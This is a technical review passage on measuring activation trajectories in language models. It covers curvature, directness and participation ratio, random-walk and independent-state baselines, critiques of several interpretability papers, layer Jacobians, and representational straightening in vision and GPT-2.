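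### Speed, curvature and participation ratio

Once the states x(1), x(2), ... are fixed, the basic measurements are simple. A step is the difference between successive states, v(k) = x(k+1) − x(k), and the speed is its length, in units of distance per layer or per token. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, define curvature as the angle between one step and the next:

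c(k) = arccos( v(k) · v(k+1) / (‖v(k)‖ ‖v(k+1)‖) )

They average it over all the tokens in a text. An angle of 0 means that the path continues straight ahead, 90 degrees that it turns at a right angle, and 180 degrees that it reverses. Here is a path with four states:

| State | Step to the next state | Speed | Angle to the following step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 | 53° |
| (3, 4) | (6, 0) | 6 | 53° |
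| (9, 4) | (3, −4) | 5 | – |
| (12, 0) | – | – | – |

For the first angle, the dot product of (3, 4) and (6, 0) is 18 and the product of their lengths is 30, so the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is 53 degrees.

The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the states spread over. It uses the variances λ along the principal components:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

In the example the variances are 22.5 and 4, so the participation ratio is (22.5 + 4)² / (22.5² + 4²) = 1.34. It would be 2 if the variances were equal and 1 if one of them were zero. Like PCA, the participation ratio doesn't depend on the order of the states. Visiting the same four states in the order (0, 0), (9, 4), (3, 4), (12, 0) leaves it at 1.34 but raises both angles to 156 degrees.

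Gjølbye and colleagues also measure directness, which is the distance from the first state to the last divided by the length of the path. The example has a directness of 12 / 16 = 0.75. Other researchers report the inverse, the length-to-chord ratio, which is 1.33 here.

Several published measures are functions of the same angle. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* reports one minus its cosine. Hosseini and colleagues present Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points, as a complementary measure. Because they first scale every step to length 1, it equals 2 sin(c/2), where c is the angle already defined. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weak evidence that a result is robust.

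The window of tokens also matters, because one that included later tokens would contain information about the words the model was about to predict. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by giving each token the average of three angles, the last of which uses that token and the two before it. The average therefore covers five tokens, ending with the current one.

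### Chance values for angles and distances

Two kinds of random sequence serve as reference points, and their expected angles differ. In the first, the states are independent draws from the same distribution. The second is a random walk, in which the steps are independent and each state is the sum of all the steps so far.

Suppose that three states a, b and c are independent, and subtract their common mean. In a space with many dimensions, independent vectors are nearly at right angles, so a·b, b·c and a·c are all close to zero, and the squared length of each vector is close to some value s². The two steps are b − a and c − b. Their dot product is

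b·c − b·b − a·c + a·b ≈ −s²

Each step has a squared length of about 2s², so the cosine is −s² / 2s² = −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. The geometry gives the same angle, because the three states are equally far apart and form an equilateral triangle, and a path around that triangle turns by 120 degrees at each 60-degree corner. The path appears to double back because both steps involve b, which is the end of the first step and the start of the second.

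In a random walk the steps are independent, so the cosine between two steps is close to 0 and the angle is close to 90 degrees. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, use 90 degrees as their reference for depth trajectories because random vectors in high dimensions are almost orthogonal. This reasoning is correct for random steps but not for random states.

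There is a continuous range between the two cases. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, study a process in which a pull towards the origin acts at every step:

x(t) = (1 − α) x(t−1) + noise

With α near 0 this is a random walk, and with α = 1 the states are independent. Once the process has settled, the correlation is ρ = 1 − α between neighbouring states and ρ² between states two steps apart. In units where each state has squared length 1, the dot product of successive steps is 2ρ − 1 − ρ² = −(1 − ρ)², and the squared length of a step is 2(1 − ρ). The cosine between successive steps is therefore −α/2, which falls from 0 to −1/2 as the pull gets stronger.

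The table gives the chance values for a path of n states and T = n − 1 steps in a space with far more than n dimensions. The last two rows use the PCA results described below.

| Measurement | Independent states | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of successive steps | −1/2 | 0 |
| Curvature | 120° | 90° |
| Directness | 1/T | about 1/√T |
| Participation ratio | about n − 1 | 2.5 if the walk is long |
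| Variance on the first two components | about 1/(n − 1) each | 61% and 15% if the walk is long |

The angles do not depend on the number of states, even if only every tenth state is kept, but directness depends on length. A random walk of 100 steps has a directness of about 0.1, and one of 400 steps about 0.05. If a model writes four times as much about a hard problem as about an easy one, its path on the hard problem will appear half as direct even if nothing else about the computation has changed.

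Gjølbye and colleagues found this effect in practice. They recorded models solving 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, and harder problems appeared to produce less direct paths. For each model and layer, they then predicted directness from the logarithm of the solution's length and kept only what the prediction did not explain. The relationship reversed in all three subjects, so harder problems went with more direct paths than the length of their solutions would predict. Because a correction like this can go wrong if the assumed curve has the wrong shape, they repeated the analysis with other curves, including the inverse square root that a random walk would follow, and with solutions of matched length.

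### Why random walks look smooth

PCA plots of trajectories often show smooth curves, with a few components accounting for most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a random walk produces the same pattern. They were studying how a network's weights change during training, but the proof applies to any sum of many independent steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps.

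The argument starts from the steps. In high dimensions they are nearly at right angles to one another, so the similarity between two states depends only on how many steps they have in common. This gives a simple matrix of similarities between all pairs of times. Its eigenvectors are cosine waves, and the eigenvalue of the kth wave is proportional to

1 / (1 − cos(πk/n)) ≈ 2n² / (π²k²)

Slow waves therefore carry far more variance than fast ones. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so the kth component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The squares of all the shares add up to 0.4, so the participation ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5, as in the table. A walk of a thousand independent steps in ten thousand dimensions can therefore appear to occupy only two or three dimensions.

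The plots are smooth because each component traces a cosine over time. The first component completes half a cycle and the second a full cycle, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give loops and figures of eight called Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots closely matched the predicted curves.

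Depth trajectories are prone to this problem because the residual stream is a running sum. If every layer added a correction unrelated to the others, the path would be a random walk, and PCA would show it as an arc. A depth trajectory of Llama 2 7B has 33 states, counting the embedding. The formula assumes a long walk, but the exact calculation for 33 states joined by equally long steps also gives 61% and 15% of the variance for the first two components. An arc that captures three quarters of the variance is therefore not evidence that the layers' corrections are coordinated. If the corrections also share a constant drift, the first component of a long walk follows the drift, and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without it.

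Similarity between plots is not convincing evidence either. According to *Random Walks in the High-Dimensional Limit I* (2022), a random walk "freezes" as the number of dimensions grows, meaning the distances between its points stop varying from one walk to another. Two unrelated walks then have the same shape and differ only in orientation. The same arc can therefore appear for different prompts, or in different models, without any shared computation.

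Independent states are the more natural reference for token trajectories because a token's activation is not the sum of the preceding tokens' activations. However, neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be fully independent, since they share most of their context.

High dimensions also make attractors harder to find. In the process with a pull towards the origin, noise pushes the state outwards in so many directions that it never reaches the origin. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the state instead wanders over a sphere whose radius, in units of the typical noise step, is 1/√(α(2 − α)), or 2.3 when α = 0.1. A researcher who expects states to gather at one point could miss a real pull towards it.

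### The oscillation in *The Geometry of Thought*

Anderson recorded more than 25,000 token trajectories from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, as they reasoned about law, science, mathematics and code. One main finding is a universal "coherence" of about −0.4, with values of −0.40 in six of the eight combinations of subject and model and −0.42 in the other two. Anderson takes this to mean that reasoning zigzags through the space of activations, and proposes that attention moves the state in one direction while the feedforward part of each layer (which processes each token separately) moves it in another.

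Anderson defines coherence as the average cosine between successive steps, measured from token to token at the last layer. Anderson correctly treats zero as the value for a random walk but gives no value for independent states, so the comparison with them here is this report's own. Independent states would give −0.5, so the models' paths zigzag slightly less than independent states would. A cosine of −0.4 corresponds to an angle of 114 degrees, which is 6 degrees below the angle for independent states and 24 degrees above that for a random walk. In the process with a pull towards the origin, it corresponds to α = 0.8, or a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring states.

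This also makes the constancy that Anderson finds remarkable less surprising, because the value of −0.5 does not depend on the subject, the length of the text or the size of the model. The proposed mechanism does not fit the measurement well either. Attention and feedforward processing alternate within each layer, so any opposition between them should appear across layers, but coherence compares the last layer's output for one token with its output for the next.

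This doesn't prove that the states are nearly independent, because a slow drift with large variation specific to each token could give the same number. A simple test would be to shuffle the order of the states within each answer and measure coherence again. If the shuffled paths gave −0.5, the remaining 0.1 would depend on token order, and researchers could then check whether it varies with the subject.

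Anderson's other main result is that the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance in activations for law prompts fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, while for mathematics it was 501 in both. Anderson calls the drop crystallisation and interprets it as a reorganisation of legal reasoning. But the methods section defines this count over the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so it describes only the starting points of the trajectories.

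The repeated 501 should also be checked, because it may reflect a limit set in the program. Anderson reports the ratio of this count to a similar count within single trajectories, and dividing the first count by that ratio gives 51 for the second in four of the eight conditions. A program that computed at most 500 and 50 components, and never reached 95%, could return exactly 501 and 51. Anderson mentions no such limit, so this is only a conjecture. If it is right, the unchanged value for mathematics is a ceiling and can't be used to judge whether the geometry changes with scale. Sample size also limits the count. Code had the lowest counts, 115 and 92, but it had only 164 problems, and PCA on 164 points cannot find more than 163 components.

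### Controls

Real activations are neither independent draws nor a perfect random walk, so the chance values are only a starting point. Experimenters also need controls that keep some properties of the real data and remove others.

Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each passage, which changes only their order, and the straightening they had found in natural text diminished. The architecture and the choice of words therefore cannot fully explain the straightening. The result does not show which feature of ordered text matters, because shuffling destroys grammar, meaning and predictability together, and also gives the model an input unlike almost anything in its training data.

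Pandey and colleagues ran their prompts through networks with the same architecture but random weights, which removes everything the model has learned. A path that looks the same before and after training reflects the design of the network, such as the fact that each layer adds to its input. They also shuffled the order of the layers, but this control is easy to pass. A shuffled path has a curvature near 120 degrees, so even a random walk, with a curvature of 90 degrees, would appear to have meaningful structure by comparison. Similarly, any measurement that rises steadily with depth will stop doing so when the layers are out of order. One of their captions describes a plotted result as "mock data", so the paper is more useful for the design of its controls than for its numbers.

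Shuffling the labels is an important control when researchers compare conditions such as honest and dishonest answers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 100 examples into any two groups, even if the groups are random. If two groups of trajectories diverge along the best separating direction, that is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless the direction also separates new examples. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, shows how much separation the procedure produces by chance.

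Surrogate data can also be used to test a more specific explanation, such as whether steps in random directions would produce the same bends. Di Sipio and colleagues took the depth trajectories of 100 words and made 1,000 surrogates for each, keeping the length of every step but randomizing its direction. In the standard version of BERT, 25 of the 1,100 real angles between successive steps were below 80 degrees and 20 were above 100, while the surrogates had almost none in either range. The researchers conclude that chance cannot explain the bends.

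The surrogates used by Di Sipio and colleagues make the test too easy. In BERT's 768 dimensions, the angle between two random directions varies around 90 degrees with a standard deviation of only 2 degrees, so a value below 80 almost never occurs. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which widens the spread of angles even when steps are random. Random steps spread evenly over about 140 dimensions would put 2% of the angles below 80 degrees and 2% above 100, which is close to what BERT shows. Di Sipio and colleagues write that their control accounts for this unevenness, but choosing directions uniformly removes it. A stricter surrogate would draw random steps with the same covariance as the real ones, much like the surrogates Elsayed and Cunningham built for neural recordings. Another of their results would probably hold under this stricter test. The average length-to-chord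 ratio was 5.29 in BERT and 3.42 in the surrogates, close to the √12 = 3.46 expected for a random walk of 12 steps. Uneven but independent steps would hardly change that figure, so BERT's steps must partly cancel one another.

If a static probe, a linear probe on a single activation, predicts an outcome as well as the whole trajectory does, the simpler method is enough. Gjølbye and colleagues trained probes to predict a problem's difficulty from the last token of the prompt and tested them on held-out problems. On the programming problems, the link between difficulty and corrected directness was clearly stronger in the reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts, but the probes showed no matching difference. Better linear access to difficulty at the start is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, the two methods use different information, because the trajectory includes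 the written solution and the probe uses only the prompt. A probe on activations from partway through the solution would be a harder test of whether the trajectory adds anything.

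## How activations move through the layers

A depth trajectory is a running sum of corrections, each of which depends on the state before it. Programs that simulate planets or fluids also work step by step, so some researchers treat a transformer's layers as successive moments of a continuous motion. Others have measured how activations in trained models change from layer to layer, and how perturbations to them develop.

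### Layers as steps of a differential equation

The simplest way to solve dx/dt = f(x, t) on a computer is Euler's method, which takes short steps of length γ:

x(t + γ) ≈ x(t) + γ f(x(t), t)

With γ = 1 and one step per layer, this is the formula for the residual stream. *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) applied the comparison to transformers by treating each token as a particle. Its equation has a diffusion term for the influence of the other particles, which corresponds to attention, and a convection term for the particle's own motion, which corresponds to the feedforward part. The transformer applies these in turn, as a solver does when it splits a difficult equation into two easier ones.

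The correspondence holds by definition, because Lu and colleagues define the two terms as whatever attention and the feedforward part compute, so it would hold equally well for random weights. If trained layers approximated a smooth motion, taking shorter steps would hardly change the result. But the result can depend heavily on step length even in simple cases. For dx/dt = −x, starting at x = 1, one Euler step of length 1 gives 0, two steps of length ½ give 0.25, and the exact answer at time 1 is 0.37.

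Lu and colleagues tested a new architecture that puts half of the feedforward step before attention and half after it, as a more accurate solver would. Networks with this layout outperformed ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters on all the tasks they tried. This makes the equation a useful source of designs, but it doesn't show that the layers of an existing model follow a smooth path.

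Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, derived a prediction about the paths. They keep every token's vector at length 1, as an idealisation of the normalisation step in real transformers, and let the tokens attract one another:

dx(i)/dt = P( Σⱼ w(i, j) x(j) ), where w(i, j) is proportional to exp(β x(i)·x(j))

The weights w(i, j) add up to 1 for each token i, and P removes any movement that would change the token's length. A larger β gives more weight to similar tokens. If two tokens are at right angles and β = 1, each gives itself a weight of 0.73 and the other 0.27, so each starts to turn towards the other at 0.27 radians per unit of time. In the simulations with many tokens, a few clusters form quickly and then merge slowly until all the tokens point in the same direction.

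In a trained model called ALBERT, the tokens of a Wikipedia paragraph became more similar over 24 layers, and more similar still when Geshkovski and colleagues ran it for 48. However, ALBERT is a favourable case because, unlike in most transformers, all its layers share the same weights and so apply the same rule repeatedly. The equation also omits the feedforward part and replaces the learned attention matrices with identity matrices. Mathematicians have proved clustering for some other versions of attention, including one in which the starting positions determine where the clusters form, according to *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025).

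### Sixty-four sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured depth trajectories directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 to 500 characters and recorded the last token's activation twice in each of the 32 layers, before attention and before the feedforward part. This gave 64 states of 4,096 numbers for each passage. They call each of the 4,096 coordinates a unit, by analogy with a recorded neuron.

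Fernando and Guitchounts correlated each unit's values at successive sublayers across the passages. The correlations exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and then rose. Attention changed the units less than the feedforward part did. The high correlations surprised them because the architecture gives no special meaning to individual coordinates of the residual stream.

The residual connection is enough to explain this correlation. If a sublayer adds a correction that is uncorrelated with a unit's current value and has 56% as much variance, the correlation between the old and new values is 1/√1.56 = 0.8. The rise in correlation is also unsurprising, because the sum of the corrections grows while each new correction may not. In a random walk with equal steps, the correlation between successive states is 0.71 after one step and 0.99 after fifty.

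The change in speed is harder to attribute to chance, because a random walk with equal steps has a constant speed. Llama's activations sped up in the later layers, most steeply in the last third. The cosine between successive states also rose, which means their direction changed less at each step. Both can happen if the corrections grow but the activations grow proportionally faster. For example, adding a correction of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 gives a cosine of 0.89, and adding one of length 20 to a state of length 100 gives 0.98. So faster movement in the residual stream does not necessarily mean that the later layers do more.

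Fernando and Guitchounts also report that mutual information between successive sublayers fell sharply in the early layers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, including through nonlinear relationships. It should normally rise with the correlation. For two normally distributed variables, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), which is 0.51 at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.16 at 0.95. They call the conflict an apparent paradox and suggest that the model redistributes information over more dimensions.

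The reported drop may have a simpler explanation, because their formula adds up probability densities without multiplying each by the area it covers. If a unit's activations double in size at both sublayers, the joint density falls to a quarter. The sum over a fixed number of points would fall by the same factor, although true mutual information does not depend on scale. Activations grow with depth, which could account for some or all of the drop.

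### Rotations in single units

Fernando and Guitchounts next plotted each unit's value against its gradient, which is how fast the value changes from sublayer to sublayer. The units traced loops, often spiralling outwards, and averaged 10.74 rotations over the 64 sublayers. When the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, the average fell to about zero. They compare the loops to unstable periodic orbits, which are closed paths that a system leaves after a small disturbance.

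Almost any fluctuating quantity makes loops in such a plot. While the value rises, its gradient is positive, so the point is above the horizontal axis and moves right, and while the value falls, the point is below the axis and moves left. The point therefore tends to circulate clockwise, even if nothing in the system rotates.

Fernando and Guitchounts do not calculate how many rotations a random walk would make, but their formula makes this possible. Let s(l) be the change in a unit's value between sublayers l and l + 1, and suppose that they used the standard estimate of the gradient, the average of the changes before and after each point. Each step of the path in the plane is then

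( s(l), [s(l+1) − s(l−1)] / 2 )

If the changes are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, successive steps turn clockwise by an average of π/(2√2) radians, or about 64 degrees. A path through 64 points has 62 turns, so the total is 62 × 64 / 360, or about 11 rotations. The measured 10.74 is very close to what a random walk would produce. If the changes gradually grew, the loops would widen into spirals, but their number would not change much.

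The shuffled data probably gave zero rotations because the researchers calculated the gradients first and then shuffled the finished points. After such a shuffle, a positive gradient no longer means that the next point lies to the right, so the path has no preferred direction. If they had shuffled the values first and then calculated new gradients, the result should still have been several clockwise rotations, because each gradient would again describe how the shuffled values changed. The paper describes the control only as a random reordering of the layers, so the order of these steps is an inference. Shuffling the finished points would remove the loops from any signal, so it can't show that Llama's loops are special. The rotations do not appear in the later conference version of *Transformer Dynamics*.

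### Moving a state off its path

The last experiment in the paper is closer to the perturbation tests in mice. Fernando and Guitchounts applied PCA to the states from all passages and sublayers together and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane of the first two components. While the model processed a single sentence, they replaced its activation at the start of a chosen layer with the activation for one of the grid points and checked whether the later layers brought it back.

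Their accounts of the outcome disagree:

| Account | Where the state recovers | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, abstract and discussion | Lower layers | – |
| February 2025, results | Layers 7, 15 and 23 | Layers 0 and 31 |
| Conference version | Layers 0 and 7 | Later layers |

Only layer 7 recovers in all three, if it counts as a lower layer. Part of the disagreement may come from using different measures. The arrows in the plots show movement over the 12 sublayers after the replacement, while the results also compare the disturbed path with the normal one. A state moved at layer 0 could start back towards its old position and still end far away. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the moved states do not rejoin the normal path by the last sublayer. The layers also differ in how much of the network is left to correct the error or make it worse, with nine layers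 after a replacement at layer 23 and 32 after one at layer 0.

The replacement is also a large change. A grid point specifies only two coordinates, and the procedure sets all the others to their averages over all passages and layers. Even moving a state to a grid point on the plotted path would therefore erase most of what distinguishes the sentence and give an early state features of much later ones. Fernando and Guitchounts note that subtler changes might have different effects, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from another input. A useful baseline would be a network whose corrections do not depend on the disturbance, because the displacement would then stay the same size at every layer. Movement back towards the path means little unless the displacement shrinks relative to that baseline. In the conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary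 and leave open whether the effect comes from training or from the architecture.

### What a layer does to a small push

Every possible small push to a layer's input can be studied at once with the layer's Jacobian:

J(l) = ∂h(l+1)/∂h(l) = I + ∂f/∂h(l)

As in fixed-point analysis, each entry of the Jacobian gives the effect of a tiny push to one unit on another. The identity matrix I comes from the residual connection, which passes every push on unchanged, and the other term comes from the layer's own computation. If an eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value, a push along its eigenvector shrinks. The boundary was zero in the equation dx/dt = f(x) because the Jacobian there described a rate of change instead of the next state.

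A Jacobian can greatly amplify a push even when its eigenvalues are small. For example, a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it turns the push (0, 1) into (10, 0.5). If the same matrix acted repeatedly, the push would grow about tenfold before eventually dying away. Such a matrix is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The growth can be seen in its singular values, which measure how much it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions.

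*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed these matrices for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 passages. OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from different stages of training, so the researchers could also analyse it before training, when its weights were random, and after 471,000 and 1.41 million training steps. The untrained copy provides the baseline that the 2025 paper lacked.

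The Jacobians that the authors call exact are exact only for an artificial input. The authors passed the last token's activation through each layer alone, without the rest of the passage. With no other tokens present, all the attention goes to that token itself, so the Jacobian omits how a small change in the activation would alter which earlier tokens it attends to. The feedforward part also receives a different input than it did in the full passage. The results therefore mainly describe how a layer transforms a single token, and leave out attention between tokens, the part of the computation that most distinguishes transformers from simpler networks.

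In Llama, the first five layers stretched some directions about a million times more than others. This ratio fell to between a hundred and a thousand in layers 5 to 19, then rose again. The share of eigenvalues larger than 1 also fell in these middle layers, to between 17% and 30%, although an appendix gives a range of 33% to 61% across layers. A smaller share would fit the better recovery from layers 7 and 15 in the earlier experiment, but it would not prove that there is an attractor, because a push along a direction whose eigenvalue is still larger than 1 could grow.

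About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex in every model and layer, and Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers send information through rotating patterns at every depth. Chance also explains this figure, because a random real 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has on average only about √(2 × 4,096 / π) = 51 real eigenvalues, so almost 99% are complex. The percentage also doesn't measure how far each pattern rotates.

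When an activation is pushed in one of the directions that a layer stretches most, Llama's early layers turn the push in an almost unrelated direction. The late layers mostly preserve its direction. The overlap between the 64 most stretched input directions and their outputs rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and 0.016 is chance.

One explanation for the rising agreement is that the residual connection increasingly dominates, so late layers pass most pushes through unchanged. This explanation predicts a small contribution from the layer itself, J − I, yet Fernando and Guitchounts say that they ruled it out because J − I stayed below about 0.20 throughout. They also found that the size of J − I relative to J fell from 0.96 to 0.52, and they attribute the rising agreement to the identity term after all. The growth of the residual stream could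 cause this fall, because each layer first rescales its input to a standard length, so the same small push has less effect when the activation is already large.

### What training adds

Multiplying the Jacobians together gives the effect of a push at the first layer on the final state. Fernando and Guitchounts measure how many directions matter in this product by its effective rank, which uses the singular values σ:

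exp( −Σ p(i) ln p(i) ), where p(i) = σ(i)² / Σ σ(j)²

Two equally stretched directions give an effective rank of 2. If one of them has 90% of the total, it is 1.4.

Llama's effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together, and Gemma's was 5.9 over its 42 layers. In OLMo, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so the narrowing is at least partly learned. The paper calls this drop two orders of magnitude, but it is about eightfold. The true reduction may be larger, because the researchers kept only 512 directions when multiplying the layers' matrices, which caps the untrained network's effective rank.

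The low effective rank shows that Llama's final state is far more sensitive to changes along a few input directions than along the rest. Fernando and Guitchounts infer that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions are preserved to the end, and that this limits how many independent features the model can carry from input to output. Effective rank does not support such a strong conclusion, because it can be low even when no direction is lost. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of only 20. The sensitive directions may also differ between inputs, and the Jacobians describe only small changes.

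To find which part of the Jacobians causes the narrowing, the researchers split each layer's average Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a non-normal part, which produces temporary growth like that in the example with the number 10. Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4 in Llama and from 55.5 to 314 in OLMo. Replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size raised the rank further in both models. This is good evidence that the learned arrangement of the non-normal part matters within the linear approximation, but the researchers did not make either change in a running model.

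Training also affected which units a layer amplifies. The researchers connected units whose activations rose and fell together across the passages, and used a standard algorithm to divide them into communities. They then compared units that link several communities with units connected mostly within one. Before training, pushing a linking unit did not have a significantly larger effect than pushing the other kind in any of OLMo's 32 layers. It did in 14 layers midway through training and in 24 at the end. In Gemma, the effect was larger in 4 of 42 layers and smaller in 13, mostly early and middle ones. The differences were moderate at best, with a median of a quarter of a standard deviation in fully trained OLMo.

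The communities accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes did, but this is not good evidence of learned organisation, because the effect appeared in every layer of the untrained network and was stronger there than in any trained one. Neighbouring layers showed little coordination in most of the models. The directions that one layer stretched most overlapped with those that the next layer stretched most at about the chance level, except in the middle layers of trained OLMo. A smooth plot of a depth trajectory therefore does not imply that each layer continues what the previous one began. This weak coordination, along with the different weights in each layer, complicates fitting a single equation of motion to the states, as Koopman methods do.

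### Depth compared with time in the brain

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing*, compared depth trajectories with the brain activity of people reading. They used electroencephalography (EEG), in which scalp electrodes measure the combined electrical activity of many neurons every few milliseconds or less. The recordings came from 12 people reading 1,050 English sentences and 10 people reading two Chinese texts. The researchers gave the same material to 16 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

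They first used regression to predict the EEG from the activations at each layer. The best correlation between the predictions and the recordings was 0.51 for English and 0.17 for Chinese. The middle-to-high layers usually gave the most accurate predictions. The researchers relate these layers to the N400, a change in the EEG about 400 milliseconds after a word that is larger when the word does not fit its context. Like a linear probe, this regression shows that the activations contain certain information, in this case information related to the brain's response. The model and the brain may still arrive at that information by different steps.

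To compare EEG and language models step by step, Xiao and colleagues treated each successive window of EEG, and each layer of a model, as a state. They measured the distance and the angle between neighbouring states. This angle differs from curvature, which compares steps rather than states. The EEG fluctuated throughout, while the models changed little until a surge at or near the last step. The researchers interpret the models' pattern as silent analysis followed by late integration.

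The surge may have a more ordinary cause. *Transformer Dynamics* also reported that Llama's activations sped up towards the end, and that larger steps went with smaller changes of direction. The software library that Xiao and colleagues used may also have contributed to the surge, because for Llama and similar models it normally returns the last state after an extra normalisation. If they used that state, the final step would include an abrupt change of scale unrelated to integrating meaning. Measuring the last layer's output before normalisation would show whether this explains the surge.

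Xiao and colleagues also plot the first principal component of the model's and the brain's trajectories. Both progress systematically, which they take as a sign that the model captures dynamics like the brain's, but a random walk would progress in the same way. One of their similarity scores multiplies the cosine between the two states by the cosine between their changes. If the model's states were exactly opposite to the brain's at every step, both cosines would be −1 and their product would be +1, as for identical paths. Only a separate penalty for different distributions would lower the score. They report no comparison with untrained models or shuffled layers, so it is unclear how much similarity to expect by default.

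The pairing of layers with moments in a brain recording is also arbitrary. A reader's brain receives new words during the recording, but a model's layers all process the same text. Stretching or compressing either sequence would move its peaks without changing the computation. Even a close match could come from two systems that follow different rules, as the competing explanations for rotations in motor cortex illustrate. A stronger test would treat unexpected words as perturbations and measure how far each one displaces the model's trajectory through the layers. If that displacement predicted the size of a reader's N400 better than the word's improbability did, the trajectory would provide information that the model's output does not.

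## How activations move along a text

Vision scientists have proposed that neural activity should trace a straight path over time, because an animal could then predict the next state by extending the line. Since 2023, researchers have tested this temporal straightening hypothesis on token trajectories in language models. In trained models, these trajectories bend less in the middle layers than in the first layer. They stay far from straight, however, so it is unclear how the change would help a model predict.

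### Straight paths in vision

Suppose a bright dot moves from left to right across a camera with three pixels. The frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the path through them turns by 120 degrees. Repeating the last step to predict the next frame gives (0, −1, 2), which is not a possible image. A visual system that represented the dot's position would represent the frames as 1, 2 and 3, and repeating the last step would correctly give 4.

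In 2019 Hénaff and two colleagues studied such paths in human perception, measuring the distance between frames by how well people could tell them apart. They found that natural videos follow straighter paths in perception than in pixels. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, then looked for the effect in the primary visual cortex (V1) of anaesthetised macaques. They showed single frames from short videos in random order, for 200 milliseconds each, and afterwards put the responses back into the order of the video. The neurons therefore could not respond to motion between frames, and any straightening had to come from the way V1 represents still images. For comparison, the researchers simulated neurons that had the same noise as the recorded ones but followed a path as curved as the one in pixels.

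The paths in V1 were straighter than the simulated ones by a median of 9.9 degrees across 127 combinations of a video and a group of neurons, though only 23 of those combinations were significantly straighter on their own. The researchers also made artificial videos that faded from the first frame of a natural video to its last. In the three-pixel camera, the frame halfway through such a fade would be (0.5, 0, 0.5), a double exposure. A fade follows a straight path in pixels, but its path in V1 was more curved than the simulated one by a median of 24.4 degrees, so V1 doesn't straighten every sequence.

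The effect is larger in human perception. *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* reports median curvature reductions of 40 to 59 degrees, depending on where in the visual field people saw the videos.

It is less clear that straightening comes from learning to predict. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, did not straighten videos, so Hénaff suggested that only systems with a predictive objective would do so. But Toosi and Issa (2022), in *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, found straightening in networks of the same general type whose output is robust to small changes in an image. Niu, Simoncelli and Savin (2024), in *Learning robust neural representations by straightening natural videos*, make straightness itself the goal of training and propose it as a single objective for both prediction and object recognition.

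### Sentences in GPT-2

In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) applied the hypothesis to language models by treating each token as a video frame. They passed 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and measured the average curvature of each sentence at every layer. Curvature fell from around 120 degrees in the first layer to around 110 near layer 20, then rose again in the late layers for some sentences. The same network with random weights showed no systematic change, so the architecture alone does not produce the drop.

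The drop in curvature was larger in larger models, across five versions of GPT-2 with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained a 12-layer model on four datasets of different sizes. Training on 1 million words produced almost no straightening. The effect increased with more text up to 100 million words but was no larger at 1 billion. They suggest that straightening is why larger models and models trained on more text predict better. The trend is equally consistent with straightening being a by-product of something else that improves with size and data.

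They consider their third experiment the most direct test of whether a model predicts by extending a line. If it does, its activations should follow straighter paths for its own text than for human text. They gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and let it write seven more, always choosing the most probable token. From about layer 7 onwards, the model's continuations had lower curvature than the human ones. But choosing the most probable token tends to produce repetitive text. In their example, the model continues "He is a" with "very good player, he is a", while the human author wrote "young pup and will learn over". Repetition and common words could lower curvature whether or not the model extrapolates.

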